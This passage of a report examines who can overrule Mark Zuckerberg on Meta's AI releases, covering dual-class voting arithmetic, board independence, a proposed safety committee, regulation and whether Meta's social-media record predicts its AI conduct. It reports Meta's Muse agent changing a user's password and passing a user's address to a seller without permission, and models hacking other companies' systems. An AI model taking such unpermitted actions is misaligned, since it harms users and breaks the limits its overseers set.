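Both episodes came after the chatbot decisions of 2024 and after Zuckerberg had rebuilt the AI organisation under Wang. Meta may be more cautious about security dangers, which frighten governments and could bring down its own systems, than it was about teenagers' conversations with AI companions. Sophie Zhang found a similar pattern in Meta's social media business, where managers moved fastest when a problem threatened the company in countries that mattered to it.

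The table compares each kind of conduct with the AI case that most resembles it, or that counts against it.

| Conduct alleged earlier | AI case | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Internal practice departed from the public rules, as with cross-check | Chatbot rules that allowed "sensual" talk with children | Strong; Meta confirmed the document but called the passages errors |
| Meta changed course only after exposure | Chatbot changes after the reports by the Journal and Reuters | Strong on the order of events; Meta's later ban on AI characters for teenagers went further than courts had required |
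| Zuckerberg refused a remedy that safety staff wanted, as with the news feed and the filters | Parental controls for chatbots, 2024 | Fairly strong; colleagues reported his decision, he supported other limits, and no message gives growth as the reason |
| A technically accurate figure gave a false impression, as with the proactive rate | Llama 4's score on LMArena | Moderate; similar method, but smaller stakes and quick discovery |
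| Too many employees could see personal data, as Baig alleges at WhatsApp | Exposure of employees' recorded activity | Partial; Baig's claim is unproved, and Meta suspended the programme |
| Lawyers kept harmful findings off the record | Resistance to handing over chatbot records | Weak; litigants often object to late requests, and safety staff had put their objections in writing |
| Meta punished people who raised concerns | LeCun's departure | None; he criticised Meta publicly as he left to start a company |
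| Growth came before safety | Delay of a Muse model | Points the other way, if Zuckerberg's explanation is accurate |

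## Who can overrule Zuckerberg on AI

Meta's board can overrule Zuckerberg or dismiss him as chief executive, but he casts most of the shareholder votes that elect the board. A colleague who wanted to stop him from releasing a dangerous AI model would therefore need directors willing to defy him, and an outsider would need a law that let a regulator or judge step in.

### How he keeps a majority

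Meta has dual-class shares, which means two kinds of stock with unequal votes. A Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share ten. If Zuckerberg holds b Class B shares and a Class A shares, out of totals of B and A, his share of the votes is

(10b + a) / (10B + A)

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, gives the numbers for 1 April 2026. Zuckerberg held 341,823,978 of the 342,377,716 Class B shares and 639,347 of the 2,196,045,588 Class A shares. His share was therefore

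(3,418,239,780 + 639,347) / (3,423,777,160 + 2,196,045,588) = 3,418,879,127 / 5,619,822,748 = 60.8 percent

Zuckerberg owned only 13.5 percent of Meta's shares. If a mistake cut Meta's value by $100 billion, he would lose about $13.5 billion and the other shareholders about $86.5 billion.

Zuckerberg could own much less of Meta and still have a majority of the votes. Suppose a founder holds only Class B shares, with ten votes each, and every other share is Class A, with one vote. If he owns a fraction s of all the shares, he has a majority when 10s is greater than 1 − s, which means s must exceed one eleventh, or 9.1 percent. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. On the April figures, Zuckerberg could sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, before he lost his majority.

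In October 2026 Meta announced a third class of shares, Class C, which carries no votes. In January 2027 every shareholder will receive one for each share they own, doubling the number of shares without adding votes. In principle, a founder could then sell all his Class C shares and still control the company with about 4.5 percent of its stock. An agreement with Meta prevents Zuckerberg from selling all of his. He can sell 20 percent of his Class C shares immediately, and restrictions on the rest are meant to stop him from cashing in his stake without giving up influence, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*.

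Meta wants the new shares because its AI plans are expensive. Méndez (2026) reports in *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* that Meta's forecasts show it will have to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years. Selling Class A shares would have diluted Zuckerberg's votes, and CNA says he would not support a large sale that did so. The new shares protect his majority, but it was not in immediate danger. Meta could have issued about 1.2 billion more Class A shares, raising more than $800 billion at October's share price, before he fell to half the votes.

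On 20 October, holding companies that Zuckerberg controls, which had 56.1 percent of the votes, approved the change by signing a document. Meta's *Information Statement* (2026) told the other shareholders that there would be no meeting and that the company was not asking for their votes.

### How the other shareholders vote

At the annual meeting in May 2026, investors proposed giving every share one vote. The proposal, posted on PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, recommended phasing out the extra votes within seven years. It failed with 26 percent support. Meta does not publish votes by class of share, but they can be estimated from the totals in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). If every Class B share voted against the proposal, those shares cast 3.42 billion of the 3.65 billion votes against it, and other shares cast 1.31 billion votes for it and 0.22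 billion against. The table makes the same assumption for four other proposals.

| Proposal, May 2026 | Support among all votes | Estimated support among Class A votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Publish results by class of share | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of the data Meta's AI uses | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Link executives' pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

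ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on social issues, pointed out that publishing vote results by share class would not change voting rights. Meta's board still opposed doing so, saying the company already disclosed enough about its ownership.

The same method shows that holders of about 56 percent of the Class A votes cast withheld support from John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, but he was still comfortably re-elected. Zuckerberg received about four-fifths of the Class A votes cast. Most outside investors apparently don't want to remove him, though they want the power to do so.

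The lower rows of the table show that outside shareholders rejected all three proposals on AI and child safety by wide margins. This complicates the case for equal voting as an AI safety measure. Some shareholders may have thought the proposals were badly drafted, but these votes give no evidence that outside shareholders would restrain Meta's AI work if they had control.

### The directors

Meta classes 11 of its 12 directors as independent, which under stock exchange rules mainly means that they do not work for the company or have large financial ties to it. They can still owe their seats to Zuckerberg, and some share his enthusiasms. When Meta (2025) announced that Dana White, the head of the fighting league UFC, was joining the board, White called himself "a huge believer that social media and AI are the future". Dina Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and has since joined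 Meta's management, where she helps lead its computing programme.

Wynn-Williams made a more serious allegation, that Meta had paid its lead independent director to work on Project Aldrin, the plan to enter China. The lead independent director represents the outside directors at companies like Meta, where the chief executive also chairs the board. Robert Kimmitt, a former ambassador who now works for the law firm WilmerHale, holds the post. He joined the board in 2020, three years after Wynn-Williams left Meta, so any payment she knew about must have been for earlier work as an outside adviser.

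Meta's proxy statement does not confirm or refute that. It shows that Kimmitt received $645,605 in 2025 for serving as a director. A contract or invoice from the years of Project Aldrin would settle the matter, and without one the allegation is unproved. Even if it is true, Meta could properly have called him independent in 2020, because the exchange's test generally looks back only three years. Wynn-Williams also told senators that she had filed a shareholder resolution asking the board to investigate Meta's activity in China, according to Lima-Strong. Like any other resolution, it could not pass without Zuckerberg's votes.

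### Suing the board

Shareholders who cannot outvote Zuckerberg can sue him. In the biggest case so far, they accused him and other current and former directors and executives of letting Meta break its 2012 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. They wanted the defendants to repay Meta more than $8 billion for the resulting fines and costs. The trial opened in July 2025 in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, and the parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified. Supporters of equal voting put the payout at $190 million, about 2 percent of the claim.

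That is a large sum for a case of this kind, and it may have made directors more careful. But it came seven years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and no judge decided whether the board had failed. Delaware courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors make in good faith. Shareholders who sue over poor oversight generally have to prove that directors knowingly ignored warnings or made no real attempt to monitor the danger. A decision to release a risky model would normally count as a business decision, so a court would be unlikely to stop it in advance.

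A second case seeks an order to stop the Class C share plan, which is due to start on 19 January 2027. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that two pension and benefit funds for steamfitters and two individual investors sued on 27 October 2026. Three directors, Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, had negotiated the plan with Zuckerberg. The plaintiffs say he "bullied" the directors by threatening to block any issue of new voting shares and to leave California over a proposed tax on billionaires. They call the second threat empty because the tax would apply to anyone who had lived in the state on 1 January 2026. They also say Xu gave at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax.

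The complaint's account of the talks partly helps the directors, because it shows that they bargained over how much Zuckerberg would get. He first asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, which the three directors called "excessive". Under the final deal he gets no pay package. In January, he and every other shareholder get one Class C share for each existing share. Meta says further Class C shares will follow only if it reaches "extraordinary stock price targets" and meets other conditions. The directors' independence matters a great deal because a 2025 Delaware law largely protects a deal of this kind from challenge if a committee of independent directors approves it. But even if the plaintiffs win, they will only stop a share issue, and Zuckerberg will still have his 60 percent of the votes.

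### Meta's rules for releasing a model

Meta published its first safety framework for its most capable models in February 2025. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it sorted models into three levels of risk:

- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant help towards a catastrophe, and Meta may release it.
- **High:** the model gives significant help but does not make a catastrophe possible. Meta will not release it until safeguards have lowered the risk.
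- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, and safeguards cannot prevent this. Meta will stop development.

The word "uniquely" leaves room for argument. If a Meta model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but a competitor's model could too, Meta could say that its own model was not uniquely dangerous and keep developing it. The framework also left these judgements to Meta's own leaders, who could rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Meta a D in its July 2025 safety index, in which the highest grade was C+. The institute has strong views, and the grade predates the Muse models, but Meta scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI on the same criteria.

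Zuckerberg promised a stronger arrangement in an essay on 10 August 2026. *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026) reports that a new independent committee of Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and audit whether releases met them. The Greek technology site Infocom adds that the committee would review each release, and that Zuckerberg suggested other leading laboratories could set up similar bodies.

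Approving criteria and auditing compliance are real powers, but neither clearly includes the power to stop a release. The timing of the audit is crucial for models that Meta gives away. Meta also released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer on the day of the essay, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta cannot take back weights that other people have downloaded, so an audit that found a serious danger a month later would be of little use.

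It is unclear whether the committee exists yet. In September, Alexandr Wang wrote that labs should have independent oversight of their safety criteria for launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. In late November he defended Meta's safety record in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He mentioned the delay to Muse, an industry accord and "rigorous processes", but not the committee. The post was short, but a working committee with power over releases would have been his best example.

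If Meta does set it up, the committee could legally bind Zuckerberg, because a chief executive must obey the board. But Heath notes that he effectively decides who sits on the board. Delaware law generally lets a majority shareholder remove a director at any time without giving a reason, and in October 2026 Zuckerberg showed that he can use his votes without calling a meeting. If the committee refused to approve a model, he could replace its members.

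Doing so would require Meta to announce the change within days and might lead to resignations, lawsuits and questions from governments. The committee could therefore slow him down, which would help if he were acting in haste. Its records could also help in court, where shareholders would find it much easier to prove that directors had ignored a danger if the board's own auditors had written it down. Meta could make the committee hard to override by amending the company's charter so that only shareholders other than Zuckerberg could remove the committee's members.

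That same August, Zuckerberg reportedly made the kind of decision such a committee would have to deal with. Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns when Instinct, a startup with 14 employees, began to do well with a similar product. Zuckerberg told Wang and Nat Friedman, who leads Meta's AI products, that Muse was ready to release despite the risks, according to three unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew of recent problems in tests, including Muse changing a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September.

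Meta denies that pressure from Instinct was the reason and says it took several extra months to get the product right. Known problems since then have been minor, though in one case Muse gave a user's address to a seller without permission. The decision may well have been reasonable, since every product has faults and a changed password is not a catastrophe. But if the report is accurate, Zuckerberg made the decision himself in a meeting with two subordinates. A committee would have made a difference only if it had seen the test results and had the power to make him wait.

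### The precedent of the Oversight Board

Meta has tried independent oversight before, with its Oversight Board. Meta planned to let this panel overturn its decisions on posts, according to Fortune's *Facebook is creating an independent board to help with tough calls* (2019). Zuckerberg (2019) promised to protect its "independent judgement" and to give it the information it needed. Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust and cannot dismiss members because it dislikes a ruling, so in that respect they are better protected from Zuckerberg than Meta's directors are.

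The Oversight Board is weak because its powers are narrow. Meta has to obey its ruling on a particular post but may reject its policy recommendations. On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board had no power to block these changes, which affected far more posts than it had ever reviewed. In April the board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights, but Meta kept the main ones.

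The AI committee that Zuckerberg proposed would approve the rules themselves, which the Oversight Board never could, but it would lack the Board's protection from Zuckerberg, who could vote its members out. The Oversight Board also had trouble getting information from Meta, and learned from a newspaper how many prominent users the company had exempted from its rules. An AI committee would have the same trouble if it relied on summaries from the managers who wanted to release a model, so it would need its own technical staff and direct access to the tests.

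### What governments can make Meta do

On 29 September 2026, Meta and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which gives Meta another reason to create the committee that Zuckerberg promised. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so Wang's description of Meta as "a leader on the SI Accords" is a claim about the company's intentions.

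California's SB 53 requires Meta to publish a safety framework for its largest models and to follow it. Promises that were once voluntary are now enforceable for as long as they stay in the framework. Meta may change the framework, but it has to publish the new version and explain the change. The law does not let officials veto a release, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, an amount Meta earned in less than three minutes in 2025. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect at the start of 2027.

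The European Union's AI Act is more powerful. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $6 billion for Meta. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Of the bodies described here, the Commission comes closest to being able to overrule Zuckerberg on a particular model, although only in Europe.

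The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to prove compliance in its own way. Meta can also avoid the Act by keeping a product out of Europe. In 2024 it released a version of Llama that could interpret images, but withheld it from the European market because of regulatory uncertainty.

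In his essay, Zuckerberg argued against laws that could delay him, writing that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. The technology newsletter Platformer accused him of hypocrisy for celebrating democracy while Meta lobbied aggressively against state regulation of AI. According to Infocom, he did make one substantial offer, proposing that laboratories give government experts early versions of their models during training, along with technical staff to help find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Officials would learn a good deal about upcoming models but would have no power to block their release.

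Zuckerberg prefers to rely on liability and competition. In September he argued that companies whose models cause harm would face serious legal and financial consequences, and that users would abandon agents that did not do what they wanted, according to ETV Bharat. This is a reasonable expectation for an agent that buys the wrong flight, but much less reassuring for a model that helps a stranger build a weapon, because the victims are not customers and the damage could exceed what Meta could pay. Liability also works slowly, as the six-year wait for limits on cosmetic-surgery filters showed.

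### The case for founder control

Meta's board says that the current structure lets it and the company's managers focus on the long term. Méndez reports that the three directors who negotiated the Class C plan concluded that it was "critically important" for Zuckerberg to keep leading Meta during the competition over AI. This argument is serious, and it deserves more weight than their endorsement because the plaintiffs dispute the directors' independence.

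Safety measures often cost money now to prevent a harm that may never happen. Impatient investors could force out an ordinary chief executive who delayed a profitable model for six months, but they cannot force out Zuckerberg, so he is freer to be cautious. He has already kept funding Reality Labs, the virtual reality division, through years of losses that many investors disliked. It accounted for 18 percent of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. The votes in May also suggest that Meta's other shareholders, if they controlled the company, might give AI safety less weight than he does.

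This argument shows that Zuckerberg is free to put safety first, but not that he will. He had the same freedom in April 2020, when he protected the news feed's engagement score, and in 2024, when colleagues said he had rejected parental controls for chatbots. No shareholder could have forced either decision on him. *Monitoring Facebook* (Sale, 2023), a law review article, describes a "cycle of harm, apology, fine, repeat" and concludes that he seemingly will not or cannot limit himself. Sale writes that the board would normally set those limits. The delay to Muse is a point in his favour, but he chose it himself and reportedly ended it when a competitor appeared. It does not show what he would do if caution threatened Meta's position for years.

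Zuckerberg also argues that concentrated power is the greatest danger in AI, telling Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss. He proposes distributing the technology widely, partly by publishing models that anyone can run. Publishing weights reduces Meta's control over the people who use them, but it doesn't give more people a say in the decision to publish, which nobody can reverse.

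In 2026, according to CNA, the three directors proposed a compromise under which Zuckerberg's Class B shares would become ordinary Class A shares if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold much of his stake. He would have kept control for as long as he ran Meta and had a large investment in it, so the plan would have preserved nearly everything that supporters of founder control say they value. Zuckerberg indicated that he would not support it. The case for founder control rests on the founder's judgement and commitment, which are no reason for his shares to keep their extra votes after he has died or left.

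## Whether conduct in social media predicts conduct with superintelligence

In September 2026, the writer Dan Gardner (2026) described a Meta advertisement that, by his account, presented the company's success in connecting people through Facebook as a reason to trust it with AI. Gardner thought the same history was a reason for distrust, because Facebook had also brought hate, fraud and ruined childhoods, and Meta had "denied and lied" when the harm came out. Meta and Gardner disagree about the record, but both assume that a company's conduct in one business predicts its conduct in another.

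The critics' version of that inference has four premises:

1. In social media, Meta's leaders repeatedly put growth ahead of safety measures and told outsiders less than they knew.
2. The person who made the most important of those decisions will also make them for superintelligence.
3. The pressure on him to catch up with rivals resembles the earlier pressure to grow.
4. Outsiders again depend on Meta's own figures, so they would be slow to notice the same conduct and stop it.

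If all four are true, Meta will probably compromise on safety and candour again. That is a reason to check Meta's claims, but not to trust its rivals more, since they face similar pressure and may behave no better.

### Old accounts and willing witnesses

Several of the accounts predate changes to the company's name, its products and many of its managers. Wynn-Williams left in 2017. *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety* (Wilkins, 2026) reports Béjar's August 2026 testimony that his concerns about children's safety had been ignored, but he had raised those concerns by 2021. Most of the newer evidence does not contradict the older accounts, so their age is not a serious weakness. Zuckerberg's reported refusal of parental controls for chatbots in 2024 and Meta's later retreat from its crackdown on Chinese scam advertising both fit them. The main exception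 is the delay to Muse.

The witnesses are not a representative sample of Meta's staff either. People who leave a company happy have little reason to testify against it, and five witnesses cannot show how often managers there ignored warnings. But only two of the five, Wynn-Williams and Sattizahn, are on record as having lost their jobs. Severance deals like Wynn-Williams's also reduce critical testimony by paying critics to keep quiet. According to Lima-Strong, Wynn-Williams told senators that people had contacted her to say they remembered the same meetings, but she did not name them.

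Documents are a better answer to this objection, since an email's contents don't depend on who leaks it. But the leaker still chooses which emails the public sees. *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* (Cadwalladr, 2026) reports that Haugen photographed thousands of documents one by one. Anyone working that way will tend to pick the pages that worry them. Court cases reduce this problem because Meta can submit its own documents.

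It also matters whether different witnesses relied on the same documents. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a factory dumps waste at night, and then three neighbours tell you it does. Each report is three times as likely if the factory is guilty as if it is innocent. If each neighbour saw a lorry on a different night, the odds of guilt rise to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of 96 percent. If all three are repeating a letter from one former worker, their reports count as one, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75 percent. More neighbours repeating the letter would not raise the odds, and if the worker was mistaken, they would all be wrong.

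The table applies this to four claims about Meta.

| Claim | Who has made it | Separate evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram made many girls feel worse about their bodies | Haugen, the Wall Street Journal, senators | One leak of Meta's surveys |
| Leaders were ready to give Beijing access to users' data | Wynn-Williams, senators | One set of internal papers, which she gave to Congress |
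| Lawyers restricted research on harm | Sattizahn, Savage and four colleagues; a judge in Washington | Two: the group's disclosure, and legal advice that the court examined |
| Zuckerberg turned down safeguards that staff wanted | Haugen, Massachusetts, New Mexico | Three: the 2020 note about the news feed, his message about photo filters, and employees' messages about chatbots |

Haugen and the Journal's reporter, Jeff Horwitz, also worked out together what her documents meant. She told Cadwalladr that they were "pencilling the lines together". His articles therefore confirm that the documents exist, but they are not independent evidence for her interpretation.

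The claim about Zuckerberg's refusals has the broadest support, because different employees recorded them and the records became public by different routes. But a critic or an opponent in court selected each record. Together they show that he refused in three cases, but they are little evidence of how often he decided the other way.

### New managers under the same chief executive

The people who run Meta Superintelligence Labs did not make the decisions that the whistleblowers describe. Wang joined Meta only in 2025, and in November 2026 he wrote about the dangers of superintelligence in terms that many of Meta's critics could accept.

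Wang's post of 22 November came after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians consider the proof of this 167-year-old conjecture almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Wang reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the proof, so models will probably automate it and then improve themselves. He wrote that they now lack only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" to surpass people in every field, according to TheWrap. He found it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He also called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve,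 and said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

Social media users questioned how he could say this while competing in the race himself, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026). Wang replied the next day that he and Zuckerberg had made safety "a top focus". He cited Meta's leading part in the White House accord, the months-long delay to Muse, and "rigorous processes" that he did not describe. He added that Zuckerberg had called on all labs, including Meta's, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

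The point about computing power may be the most useful part of this defence because an auditor could check it. But Wang described a call for action, not a binding commitment, and a majority is a loose limit for a company of Meta's size. Even if Meta used 90 percent of its capacity for customers, the remaining tenth would correspond to $13 billion to $14.5 billion of its expected capital spending for 2026. The categories also overlap, since a model that writes software for customers' websites can also contribute to self-improvement when Meta's engineers use it to build the next model.

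Expansión noted that Wang did not say what the industry should do differently, and The Free Press Journal noted that he did not say whether Meta was on the default path. A few hours before Wang's first post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories agree on common limits on developing their models, based on how well researchers can understand and oversee them. Neither statement is binding, but Pachocki's includes a condition under which a laboratory should hold back development.

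Wang's defence also strengthens the case for looking at Zuckerberg's record. Wang wrote that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever", in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. If so, a leader's conduct in his previous business is relevant. New managers may give Zuckerberg better advice, but he does not have to take it, and he reportedly told Wang to release Muse despite its known problems.

### Whether Meta would fear a catastrophe more

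The pressure on Meta has changed more in form than in strength. The industry has come to regard it as trailing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Reporter.gr's *Το μανιφέστο του Μαρκ Ζάκερμπεργκ υπόσχεται να «σώσει» την Αμερική*, a Greek article based on Washington Post reporting. A company that is behind loses more by waiting than one with a comfortable lead. Wynn-Williams told the Senate in 2025 that she saw competition in AI as "a winner takes all situation". She may be wrong, but a chief executive who shares her view will see every delay as damaging.

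The older pressure also remains. Muse is a new product, but Meta, which funds it, still earns most of its money from people's attention. PPC Land, a site that covers the advertising business, found no mention of advertising in Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay on AI in August, although advertising had brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for much of the computing the essay describes.

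Defenders of Meta can reply that the possible harms are too different to compare. Bullying or poor body image on Instagram hurts users gradually and costs Meta almost nothing until someone sues. If a Meta model helped cause an epidemic, the disaster could destroy the company and endanger Zuckerberg's own family. He would therefore have a selfish reason for caution that he never had with the news feed.

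This is a good objection, but it holds only if he would recognise the danger in time. Suppose that an early release is worth $500 million to Meta and that a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion. If Zuckerberg puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, he expects to lose $1 million and releases the model. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion and he should have waited. The size of the potential loss would deter him only if he had a realistic estimate of the risk. The earlier accounts are relevant after all, because a company whose lawyers discourage staff from recording harm, as Sattizahn and Savage allege, is likely to underestimate it.

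Competition also weakens the selfish reason for caution. If Zuckerberg believes that a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, Meta loses its position by waiting and makes the world hardly any safer. Meta has also been slow to act even when it risked an expensive scandal, as with Cambridge Analytica.

Many of the harms AI might do would be gradual and hard to trace, like those on Instagram. An assistant could encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it, or flatter an adult into a bad decision, without causing anything Meta's shareholders would notice. Wynn-Williams testified that Meta was increasingly using AI to keep people engaged. Meta's record in social media is a fairly direct guide to how it would handle harms like these, but a much weaker guide to how it would handle an AI weapon or a loss of control over AI.

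### More people watching

Meta was under far closer scrutiny by late 2026 than when it negotiated with Beijing in the 2010s, when no outsider was auditing its plans. The White House had stopped some new AI systems from going into wide release, according to Reporter.gr. Meta and its competitors had disclosed cases in which their models breached other companies' systems. In September, Meta had signed the voluntary White House accord, which included a promise of outside auditors.

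Zuckerberg presented the accord to reporters as "a start", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote that Zuckerberg had drafted and circulated it himself, and that it contained no penalties or timeline. Khanna compared it to letting airlines certify their own planes. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, said self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

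If Khanna is right about Zuckerberg's authorship, Zuckerberg may want auditors because he is confident in Meta's work, or he may prefer a weak promise to the laws Congress might otherwise pass. His opposition to any policy that would slow American releases makes the second explanation plausible. Khan's verdict is fair for Meta's social media business, where a 2012 promise to the government did not prevent later privacy failures. It is too early to apply her verdict to the accord, which was days old when she spoke.

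Outside scrutiny works best on models that anyone can download, as the dispute over Llama 4 showed. But over the year before August 2026, Meta prioritized proprietary models it could charge for, as Griffin and Wagner point out in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*.

### Power, profit and carelessness

Wynn-Williams has made the boldest claim about Zuckerberg's motives. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether she believed in Zuckerberg's conversion to free speech, she said that he "wears many different costumes" and chooses "whatever gets him closest to power". She also told Senator Blumenthal that she had never sensed he had any red line.

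Sixteen months later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called it "inherently problematic" to see "an extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path for AI. He added that hoping for a benevolent absolute power "has not led to safe or positive outcomes". He proposes several competing AI systems and wants most computing power to serve people's own goals, according to Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*.

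A wish for power is hard to tell from a wish for profit at Meta, because more users have usually brought both. Clearer evidence would be someone giving up money to gain control over others, but the accounts contain almost no such cases. Wynn-Williams's main example is China, but she agreed with Hawley that Meta's interest there was "absolutely" about profit. She also said that executives never had the moral discussions she heard among ordinary staff, which sounds more like indifference than a plan to dominate. Sophie Zhang blamed haphazard accidents, and Haugen blamed incentives. Brian Boland did cite power, but alongside growth and competition.

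There is better evidence that Zuckerberg wants to keep control of Meta, since he resisted giving up his extra votes even if he died or left. But many founders hold on to their companies, and wanting to control Meta is very different from wanting to control society. The difference would shrink if one company's AI came to manage the work, money and private affairs of billions of people.

A thought experiment in Zuckerberg's essay shows the difficulty with his proposal. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. But under his plan, everyone would get a free version, and people who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction. A rich litigant could then buy more computing time for their lawyer than a poor litigant could. Meta would also supply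 both lawyers, which would create a serious conflict of interest if a user were suing Meta.

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, a commentary by a technology analyst, makes a similar point, that "access is not power". Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

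Some of Zuckerberg's promises would limit Meta's power if he kept them. For example, he writes that people will be able to trust their agent with personal material because nobody else can read it, as with encrypted messages on WhatsApp. Someone who wanted power over users would be unlikely to give up access to their private information. If Meta builds agents that way and independent engineers confirm it, that will be stronger evidence against Wynn-Williams's view than anything Zuckerberg has written.

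The essay alone cannot settle the matter, because a company that is behind has a commercial reason to want AI spread widely. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, told the Washington Post that Zuckerberg had been saying the same thing for 20 years and was now expressing an even grander wish to control the future, according to Reporter.gr. That is a lot to read into an essay that argues for the opposite. But because Meta does not have a lead, Zuckerberg has not yet had to choose between keeping one and spreading AI widely.

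### Doubts that do not depend on Zuckerberg's record

Some critics' objections to the project have little to do with Zuckerberg's character. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control something far more capable than people, and called on governments to arrange a pause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known, objected to how Zuckerberg presents the technology, saying that real superintelligence would transform the human condition far more deeply than a new consumer device, according to Newsbeast's *Βυθισμένοι στο σκοτάδι, ενώ οι ωκεανοί θα βράζουν για να ψύξουν αντιδραστήρες*, a Greek account of a Daily Mail article.

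If Aguirre is right, even a perfectly candid company with an excellent record should not build superintelligence yet. Representative Yassamin Ansari drew this conclusion from Wang's own warning and called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Her demand covers every laboratory, so it does not depend on the whistleblowers' accounts of Meta.

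Haugen comes closer to the inference about Meta's record, but she bases her view on Zuckerberg's circumstances. "It's not that Mark [Zuckerberg] is evil," she said in an interview with Connor in *Facebook whistleblower* (October 2026). She argued that society took 150 years to develop safety tests for physical products, and that Meta was the first company to sell an intangible, personalised product on a huge scale. She said Zuckerberg will "continue to make bad decisions that will impact us all" unless the conditions he works under change. She was talking about social media, but Muse is also intangible, and more personalised than any news feed.

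Wynn-Williams puts more emphasis on Zuckerberg himself. She told senators that he had proved "you cannot believe his answers", and that he was still wrapping himself in the American flag as the country entered the age of AI. Yet when Senator Durbin asked her how Meta made its gravest decisions, she too criticized the way technology companies are governed, which she said was nowhere near good enough.
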